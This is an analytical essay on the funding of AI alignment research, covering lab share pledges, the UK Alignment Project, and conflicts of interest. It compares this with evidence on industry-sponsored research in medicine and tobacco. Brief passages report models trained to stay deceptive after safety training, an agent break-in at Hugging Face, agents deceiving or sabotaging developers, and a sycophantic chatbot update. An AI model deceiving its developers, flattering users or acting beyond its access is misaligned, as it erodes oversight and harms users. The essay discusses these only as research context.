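Governments contribute less, at least in research grants. AI Forge, a program of the US agencies DARPA and NSF, offers American universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. An earlier NSF program promised $20 million over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised more than either program, with $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. NVIDIA sells chips to the labs, so it too has a stake in their growth.

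### Money, staff and compute

Labs may well be the main funders of alignment research in 2026, measured by money. Under the invented staffing figures above, Anthropic alone would outspend every funder in the table if its alignment spending equalled 8% of the value of its short-term computing contracts. Those contracts are only part of its computing bill, so the threshold is a smaller share of the full bill. But someone who excluded work on the assistant and counted only research that customers would never pay for could easily reach the opposite conclusion from the same accounts.

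The premise looks weaker when measured by staff. If half of Coefficient's $351 million paid for researchers at $300,000 to $600,000 each, the range McAleese used for companies, it would support roughly 290 to 585 people for a year, and Coefficient is only one funder. McAleese's ranges for the four companies in 2023 add up to between 25 and 95 people. Lab teams may have grown several times over since then, so the numbers could be close. Some of Coefficient's commitments also cover more than one year, which would lower the number of people supported outside the companies.

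The labs own or rent most of the hardware on which anyone can study a frontier model, and they decide who gets access to the model's internals. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI describes labs as uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but concedes that they have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry, such as theoretical and conceptual work. It adds that outside research would matter most if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale.

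An executive who cut alignment compute to please investors would do more damage than one who cut alignment salaries. Charities can hire a researcher whom a lab has let go, but they can't easily replace the researcher's access to the lab's unreleased models.

### The Alignment Project

Labs also give money to outside researchers. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government, launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British research agencies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced a second group of partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute, and a new total of £27 million.

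OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), which is 21% of the total and nearly half of the new money. The industry's full share is higher because Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed, but Manifund notes that the fund has not published a breakdown by donor.

UK AISI runs the selection, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty won grants. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, with optional computing and expert help.

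OpenAI says that its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only increased the number of vetted projects that the institute could fund. Spread evenly over 60 projects, £27 million is £450,000 each, so OpenAI's contribution covers about 12. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the institute would presumably have funded its 48 top-ranked projects anyway, and the gift added the next 12 on a list that someone else had ranked. That gives a donor very little influence over which projects are funded.

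One project that UK AISI highlights is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors control which research gets funded. LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make much of their money from agents. Another highlighted project would suit any lab, because Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a more predictable way to train models that may also make training faster and the models better. The mix looks like what a panel of academics would pick.

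OpenAI still has some influence even if it never contacts the reviewers. It decides whether to donate again, and a program that gets a fifth of its money from one company has a reason to keep that company happy. Applicants may want to use OpenAI's models in their experiments, or to work there later. Expert reviewers who have worked closely with a lab may share its views on which problems are interesting. These are reasons for UK AISI to keep public money a large share of the fund and to avoid planning future rounds around a donation it can't count on.

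The sums are tiny next to the labs' finances. At OpenAI's exchange rate, the whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 3,400 times as much, and its grant to the project equals roughly 80 minutes of revenue at its September run rate. A lab could replace the entire fund without its investors noticing, so the size of the grant is little evidence of whether OpenAI feels constrained by them. In 2023 the big labs also set up a joint fund through their association, the Frontier Model Forum. It began with a little over $10 million, named no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and seems to be winding down.

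### Giving based on lab shares

Much larger sums may come from people and foundations that own parts of the labs. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate promises backed by Anthropic shares.

The company has put 846.8 million shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the listing price of $83, that is

846.8 million × $83 = $70.3 billion

Anthropic describes this as 5% of the company, based on the number of shares on June 30. The company has issued more shares since, so at its reported $1.5 trillion valuation, this would be worth less than $75 billion.

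The board may also add 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value. The first increase would reportedly come at a share price of about $124.50. The original shares would then be worth about $105 billion, and another 2% would add about $42 billion, based on the number of shares in June. A 50% rise in the share price would therefore roughly double the fund. That rewards growth rather strongly for a fund intended to serve the public, though the board can decide not to add the extra 2%.

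Perhaps little of this money will reach alignment research. Anthropic set up the fund, a company it wholly owns, to do things that it doesn't already do in-house. Its examples are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose out because of AI. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic's public-benefit arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. That seems at least as true of the fund, which has no announced timetable for its giving.

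Employees make the second promise. About half of them are in a program that matches the shares they pledge. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion, at $95 a share. Through the match, outside shareholders pay for part of the donations. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the resulting accounting expense.

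The third promise is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Those pledges were worth about $38 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and $112 billion at the listing price. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients | Earliest large payments |
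|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and company match | About $66 billion | Employees | Mostly spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The seven founders | Mid-2027 or later |

Together that is about $248 billion. If donors gave 1% of it to AI safety, they would contribute $2.5 billion, more than all the funders in Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. This would be a one-time sum, and donors may spread their giving over decades. Many also have other plans. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes global health and animal welfare charities hoping for a share, and quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on the opportunity to fight extreme poverty.

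OpenAI's equivalent is its foundation. In June 2026 AI Coachella Valley (2026), a regional business group, put the foundation's stake at about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $220 billion. If the foundation still owned 26% in November, when OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion, its stake was worth about $325 billion. The $250 million that Manifund expects it to spend on AI safety this year is about 0.1% of the stake's June value. Only three people had publicly joined its AI team by November, and it accepts no applications for safety research, so a few people will decide how to spend one of the largest safety budgets in the world.

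### Funders that hold shares, and funders that refuse them

A foundation that owns shares in an AI lab has a conflict of interest even if no lab has ever given it money. Coefficient, which sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, wants its policy grants to be independent of any financial interest in the companies those policies would affect. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would by default donate the shares from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is a good solution because the charity has no say in AI policy and has good reason to sell the shares.

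Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes the donation as future equity, which leaves open what happens to older holdings. Bass (2026), a hostile critic writing on X, alleged that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and that the groups it supports therefore can't judge Anthropic independently. The figure is unconfirmed. If it is right, the budget for judging Anthropic would rise and fall with the company's share price. It would not follow that outside evaluators are on Anthropic's "payroll", as Bass also claims, because Anthropic would have no control over how Good Ventures spends the money.

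Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes that point about the whole field. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Redwood relies largely on grants from Coefficient. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has now gone public.

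A fall in share prices would reduce these budgets quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the labs' valuations are to drop 80% within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but thought it should be higher. Such a drop would reduce the $248 billion in Anthropic promises to about $50 billion. Chen, who runs Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money in AI, so their giving might shrink at the same time.

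Another of Chen's commenters replied that this may be fine, because safety funding is worth less if AI has stalled. That is reasonable if prices fall because the technology disappoints, but not if a lab collapses because a rival overtakes it or a government shuts it down. In those cases the technology would keep advancing while the money for studying it disappeared.

### How donors could steer research without meaning to

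The most serious worry about share-based giving is that it could favor some safety groups over others without anyone ordering it. People who join an AI lab because they want to make AI safe will tend to believe that safety-minded people should build frontier models. They work together, read the same things and own the same shares, and when they give money away, they ask for advice from grantmakers who share much of their outlook. Groups that help a lab become safer while it keeps operating will look to them like a better use of money than groups that want labs to slow down or stop. Over time only the first kind of group hires, and young researchers notice that the jobs are there.

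Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports several versions of this concern. (Transformer, a publication about AI policy, discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.) An online commenter predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, would get little, and that evaluators and alignment researchers whose work makes Anthropic look responsible were more likely to be funded.

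Differences of opinion among donors do not cancel out a bias they share. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and some of them presumably think the company is wrong about important things. Suppose 1,000 donors each decide what share of their safety giving should go to groups that favor binding limits on labs. An impartial donor would give 20%, individual views vary by about 15 percentage points either way, and owning shares in a lab lowers each donor's figure by 5 points. The individual differences nearly cancel out, because the average of 1,000 independent views varies by only 15 / √1000, or about half a point. The shared bias remains, so total giving to those groups ends up close to 15%, and the bias has moved about $50 million of every $1 billion elsewhere. A donor is unlikely to notice a 5-point bias in a judgment on which colleagues already differ by 15.

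It therefore matters whether the bias is shared, and there is some evidence on both sides. Anthropic employees have given about $400,000 to the campaigns of politicians who favor regulating AI, which one wouldn't expect from people protecting an investment. But Anthropic itself supports such candidates through a political group, so these donations don't show employees going against their employer. SFF is a better counterexample. Tallinn's stated priorities for it include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, and its giving nearly doubled in 2026. If Chen is right that Tallinn's wealth depends heavily on AI, Tallinn is funding efforts that could make him poorer.

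Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund the group. The refusal alone proves little, because a funder may reject a campaign group for its tactics or its chances of success. Every rejection has a respectable explanation, and many of these explanations will be true, so the selection argument is hard to test one grant at a time.

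Another reply is that a donor who sells their shares, or a charity that sells donated shares at once, no longer gains when the lab's price rises. Coefficient's arrangement with the malaria charity works this way. But selling removes only part of the problem. Even if the founders honored their pledges in full, they would keep 20% of their shares, worth $28 billion in total at the listing price. Most employees could not sell the bulk of their shares before the spring of 2027, and many didn't want to. When Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers. A donor who joined Anthropic because they believed in its strategy will still believe in it after selling every share.

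The strongest reply is that the work would otherwise go unfunded. The Alignment Project rejected 41 shortlisted proposals. Coefficient has said that too much of the field's charitable funding comes from it, and has asked for other donors to correct its blind spots. If a lab employee's donation pays for an interpretability researcher who would otherwise have taken a job in advertising, the field gains a researcher, whatever the donor's biases. Many of these donors come from effective altruism, a charitable movement. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who is scathing about much of that movement, said he would be very enthusiastic about employees using their money to improve their own industry.

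This reply justifies taking the money for most alignment research. It is less convincing for groups that judge the labs, because their value depends on their independence, and more evaluators won't help if they can't afford to criticize the company they evaluate. The reply also leaves out the effect on other donors and new groups. Other donors may leave a field that looks rich, and new groups may design their work to suit the donors they expect in 2027. If new donors give their money to Coefficient to distribute, the field will have more money but won't have more independent opinions about how to spend it.

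Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, requires that outside reviewers of its safety claims have no financial interest in the company. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares can still depend on donations from people who do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and co-founded Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might serve as reviewers.

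Research organizations differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from large labs. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

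A group can refuse AI money more easily if it has another source of funding. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and hopes to give away $100 million this year. That is about 5% of the $1.85 billion that the funders on Manifund's list expect to give, and the share will fall in 2027 if Anthropic's employees start giving on the scale they have promised.

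## What publication studies and other industries show about sponsored research

METR and Astralis turn down AI companies' money to protect their independence. It is still unclear how much such money changes alignment research, but there is some relevant evidence from counts of what the labs publish and from studies of medical research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that researchers have spent about 25 years comparing company-funded medical trials with trials that had other funding.

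### Eighty papers from three labs

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and also searched a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They kept 80 papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the research approach that fitted it best. Nine approaches had at least one paper, and two that outside researchers were exploring had none.

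They then considered whether a company would have commercial reasons to pursue each approach, judging whether the research would improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They left out the values of founders and staff because they could not tell how these would affect the choice between approaches. They also thought companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes grew. The forecasts in the table are therefore informed opinions about incentives.

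| Approach | Papers | Forecast for the labs' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF and its possible successors) | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness (behaving acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
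| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that might be safer than deep learning) | 2 | Little increase |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms (simple models with a deliberately induced dangerous trait) | 1 | Little increase |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Little increase |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 0 | Some increase |

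The three approaches forecast to grow little have weak commercial support for different reasons. Safety by design would not improve today's products, and the safer systems might at first be less capable. When several companies' systems cause harm together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company has less reason to study the problem. Research on model organisms resembles the hypothetical project C, which threatened the lab's own sales. A company that deliberately builds deceptive models may alarm the public and give regulators evidence for new rules. The company may also be easier to sue for negligence, because there would be proof that it knew how its products could be unsafe.

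Anthropic researchers nevertheless pioneered the study of model organisms. They trained models to be deceptive and found that the models generally stayed deceptive after safety training. A lab that cared only about profit would have had little reason to publish a result that casts doubt on the industry's safety methods, so the publication is some evidence that Anthropic gave public safety real weight. The paper dates from January 2024, when the company's revenue was still small.

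The largest category is hard to interpret because it includes both RLHF, which made chat assistants easier to sell, and debate and iterated amplification, the more ambitious methods that Christiano hoped RLHF would make possible. Delaney and colleagues expected labs to favor methods close to practical use, because the benefits come sooner and are more certain. They did not report how many of the 31 papers were of each kind, so product work could make up much or little of the category's 39% share.

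A purely commercial explanation does not fit interpretability research well either. Most customers will not notice progress in it, and university researchers can do much of it without the largest models. Anthropic published most of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's history and values may be the reason.

Their study has no comparison group. If university researchers neglected the same subjects, both groups may have done so because the subjects are difficult or unfashionable, rather than because of investors.

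### Corporate and academic papers compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares corporate and academic research on generative AI. The researchers gathered 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The corporate authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the academic ones at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The researchers divided the credit for joint papers, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Using an OpenAI model, the researchers also identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories.

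Safety research made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. But the companies concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release, and left most of the work on ethics and bias to academics.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. They found 67 corporate papers, 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI (not just those on safety), and 217 academic papers, 6% of the universities' total. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect by the companies, but the gap is only two percentage points, and universities, which have no chatbot sales to protect, also published little on these subjects.

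The individual subjects are more informative. Dividing the counts by each group's total gives these rates:

| Subject | Corporate papers per 1,000 | Academic papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Behavior, including sycophancy and persuasion | 4 | 4 |
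| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published on accuracy twice as often as universities did, and on misinformation about a third as often. We would expect this pattern if companies pay more attention to harms that reduce their sales, since an invented fact annoys the customer, while a disinformation campaign mostly harms other people. The low figure for medicine fits less well, since hospitals are potential customers. All these numbers are small. The corporate rate for misinformation represents eight papers and the rate for behavior six. None of the six is about addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. The data end in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

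A lab may reasonably specialize in research for which it has better access than anyone else, which could explain why companies do so much work on training and testing frontier models. But access cannot explain why they publish little about deployed products, since only they have the full records of how people use those products and what goes wrong. Strauss and colleagues think fear of lawsuits and competition keeps companies from publishing more of this research.

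Cost is another possible explanation. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and interviewed 17. The main obstacles to research on human subjects were lack of time and funding. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of people working with AI, while another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These obstacles help explain the universities' low numbers, but they are a weaker excuse for a company that already has millions of users and routinely runs experiments on them.

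The datasets also lack some relevant papers, which matters most in small categories, where finding two more papers can double the count. Strauss and colleagues' dataset lacks the InstructGPT paper, probably the most important publication in RLHF's move into products, and includes only an earlier OpenAI announcement of the work. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version because faulty code had excluded relevant papers. They also note that DeepMind had published work on interactions between AI systems that their search rules missed.

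### How much the labs' papers influence other researchers

The labs' choice of topics matters more because their papers are widely cited. Corporate papers in the dataset averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for academic papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues used the acknowledgments in 49,811 AI papers from ten leading conferences to identify who funded the work. They counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as industry, a broader category than the "Big Tech" of the title. For papers from 2018 to 2022, the median number of citations was 86 with industry funding, 44 with public or nonprofit funding and 10 with no declared funding.

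Their best-known result makes the gap look larger, with 12% of industry-funded papers highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% in the other two groups. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each.) An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893, mainly because there were five times as many publicly funded papers. The medians, which don't depend on a different threshold for each group, show a twofold advantage for industry funding.

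Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. But the usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%. The paper describes industry-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other industry-funded work about 2% more than average. But papers in the other two groups cited work from their own group at an even higher rate relative to average. Some industry papers are popular because they introduce useful tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The results show that companies pay for research that gets a lot of attention, but provide little evidence that this research is insular and no evidence that its findings are wrong.

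The citation data end in 2022, Delaney and colleagues' papers in July 2024, and Strauss and colleagues' in March 2025. Most of the growth in Anthropic's revenue came later. If pressure on research grows with revenue, these counts cover a period before most of that pressure developed.

### Research that stays inside the company

Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting by the journalists Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris that the lab might be publishing less for competitive reasons. They also note that DeepMind had changed from a pure research lab into the home of Google's Gemini models. Since the decline was fairly widespread, competition between labs is probably not the only cause.

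Labs have some good reasons for keeping safety research private. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model may help attackers, and that many safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them could help competitors or foreign governments. Sometimes nobody wants to spend weeks writing the paper. Keeping the details of a defense secret may protect the public. It is harder to justify withholding a way to make models more honest, since that protects the lab's lead and leaves its rivals' users with less honest models. Delaney and colleagues expected honesty research to grow because it is commercially useful, and warned that companies might not publish it for the same reason.

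Companies also differ in how much they disclose after something goes wrong. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft never published a report on what made its Bing chatbot hostile in 2023. OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of the GPT-4o update. In both cases, though, users had already seen the problem, so neither shows what a company does with a flaw that only its own researchers know about.

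Better evidence on this comes from social media. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe documents that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress. The employees alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of risks to children using its virtual reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. The paper also cites the case of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired her, while Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation.

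Technology companies generally require their scientists to get approval before publishing. This makes selective publication easy and very hard to detect, though the rule alone does not show suppression, since a company may approve nearly everything. Suppose a lab tests 20 safeguards that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the lab publishes only that result, the paper may mislead readers even if it contains no errors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper in which Facebook described a measure that had failed. They suspect something similar happened with a study in which Facebook employees reported that banning certain accounts had reduced hate speech.

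### Drugs, soft drinks and tobacco

Medicine is the best place to measure a sponsor's influence because it has thousands of trials on much the same question, most with declared funding. The largest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device companies with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

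Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favored a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The review had only four papers on side effects, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for overall conclusions.

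Sponsored studies were about as good as other studies at assigning patients to treatments and keeping track of them, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something standard quality checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the possible sources they named, from how a sponsor frames the question to how it describes the results.

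What a trial can show depends on the comparison it makes. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even if such a trial is flawless, doctors can't use it to tell whether a competitor's drug is better. Baselines also matter in AI, where InstructGPT's lead looked larger against GPT-3 than against a supervised model of the same size.

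Authors may also make their results sound better than they are. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83). An example from AI is the claim that helpfulness was maintained in Meta's trial of Love reactions, though one example doesn't show how common this is.

The effect of sponsorship also varies between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery, five of which found an association with positive results. In nutrition the effect looks much larger. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favorable result were four to eight times as high when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the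 study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded by industry alone reported an unfavorable result, while seven of the other 19 did.

The most extreme figure comes from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined whether the conclusions of reviews published between 1980 and 1995 depended on their quality, their authors' affiliations or something else. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, among the 106 reviews found, those by authors with ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is harmless. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

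The figure of 88 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that affiliated reviews were 88 times as likely to call passive smoking harmless. If 13 of every 100 unaffiliated reviews did so, the odds would be 13 to 87. Odds 88 times as high would mean that 93 of every 100 affiliated reviews did, which is about seven times as many and still a very large difference. The earlier example of 50 and 64 drug studies in every 100 gives an odds ratio of only about 1.8.

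A likely reason for the range is that some researchers had more freedom than others. A drug trial has a control group and, usually, a regulator who will read it, while someone reviewing the literature can choose which studies to believe. If AI research follows the same pattern, a lab's score on a standard public test should be less biased than its overall judgment that a model is safe to release.

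None of these comparisons assigned sponsors at random. Companies may choose to fund products they already have reason to think will work, in which case sponsored trials would have better results even if nobody distorted them. This explanation is harder to apply to the tobacco reviews, because they all assessed tobacco smoke.

Sponsors can also affect which subjects scientists study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by food companies. About 40% examined lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, and 10% examined highly processed food. Research on exercise is legitimate, but if the public hears four times as much about exercise as about processed food, people may blame the wrong thing for poor health. This analysis is the closest parallel in medicine to the counts of AI papers.

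### How far the comparison holds for alignment

Casper and his co-authors fear that AI companies will copy the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that companies are often the first to discover the harm they do. Asbestos firms saw lung disease among their own workers, and in the late 1970s Exxon's scientists accurately projected global warming, but neither the asbestos firms nor Exxon told the public. Most of the recent examples in their paper concern social media, so the paper is a warning about what could happen in alignment research and doesn't measure what has happened there.

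Independent researchers depend more on companies' cooperation in alignment than in medicine. Doctors can buy a drug and run their own trial, and epidemiologists could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission. Outsiders can send questions to a released AI model, but they need the lab's permission to examine its training data, its internal workings or unreleased versions. The lab can also withdraw the model before anyone has repeated an experiment. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes universities' growing difficulty in reproducing or contesting work on such systems.

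Alignment research is better placed in another respect, because a hidden flaw may hurt the lab itself. A cigarette company could keep selling its product for decades while its customers fell ill. A lab that gives an AI agent access to its code and computers would be among the first victims if the agent were deceiving it. Anthropic plans to have its models do more and more of its research, so it has a strong reason to find out whether they can be trusted.

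This argument works well for flaws such as sabotage and deception of the developer, but poorly for flattery or emotional dependence, which may keep customers loyal. The comparison with tobacco and soft drinks therefore fits research on how chatbots affect their users better than research on whether agents obey their makers. Having a reason to discover a flaw also doesn't give a lab a reason to publish it. Exxon, too, had good scientists and wanted to know the answer. A lab could find a serious problem, fix it in its own models and tell nobody, although in Gan's model it would gain by sharing the fix.

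Design choices could also bias alignment research without any dishonesty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. A 2010 study of Facebook's benefits for well-being counted a result as significant if its p-value (the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) was below 0.1. In a later study of the 2020 US election, people who stopped using Facebook were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but a correction for testing many outcomes raised it to 0.076, which the researchers reported as not significant, though it would have met the 2010 threshold. The later study followed the better practice, and the two were 14 years apart, so the difference may not have been deliberate. But the example shows how applying different standards to benefits and harms could make a company's research more favorable to its products.

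Companies can create a similar selection effect by choosing whom to fund. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how drug companies supported heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Those researchers could be sincere, and many became prominent because they had the money to do more work. In AI, the support might be early access to a model, which helps a young researcher publish before everyone else.

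Researchers could not simply repeat Cochrane's analysis for alignment, because it is often unclear which result favors the sponsor. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI lab may gain or lose from publishing an alarming result. Such a result can attract talented recruits and make the lab look candid, but it can also hurt the lab if regulators respond. The number of alarming papers a lab publishes is therefore a poor measure of its independence.

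Researchers could do a narrower study, comparing how often labs and outside groups reported that a model had passed when both had tested it for the same flaw. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias as large as the one in drug trials (50% against 64%), they would need roughly 200 tests from each side. Delaney and colleagues found nine papers on safety evaluations from three labs in two and a half years. One paper can report many tests, but outsiders would have to repeat them on the same versions of the models.

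So far, the evidence is mostly opinion. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 people, only one of whom worked in industry. Several doubted the neutrality of industry research. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, thought it very problematic that people trust the labs' findings because the labs have the best scientists. Others stressed how valuable the companies' data and talent are.

### Disclosure, registration and outside access

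The simplest safeguard is to require authors to say who pays them. Casper and his co-authors cite a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy, in which five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks. An update that October said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Disclosure matters more for academics with company grants, past company jobs or special access to models than for lab researchers, whose employers are already known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 people on Meta's list of funded researchers but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The gap suggests that some funding goes undisclosed, but does not prove it, because a grant need not lead to a paper.

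Medicine also has public registries, where researchers describe a trial before they run it. A lab could register a safety test in the same way, naming the model, the method and the score that would count as a failure, and promise to publish the result. Readers would then know about the tests that never led to a paper. But registration did not work perfectly for Meta's joint research with academics on the 2020 election. The researchers registered their plans in advance but disclosed about three dozen departures from the plan in one of the studies. Meta also made 63 temporary changes to reduce harmful content during the study period, which became known only later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution. A lab could likewise run a safety test privately and register it only after seeing the result, unless an outsider supervises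 the whole process.

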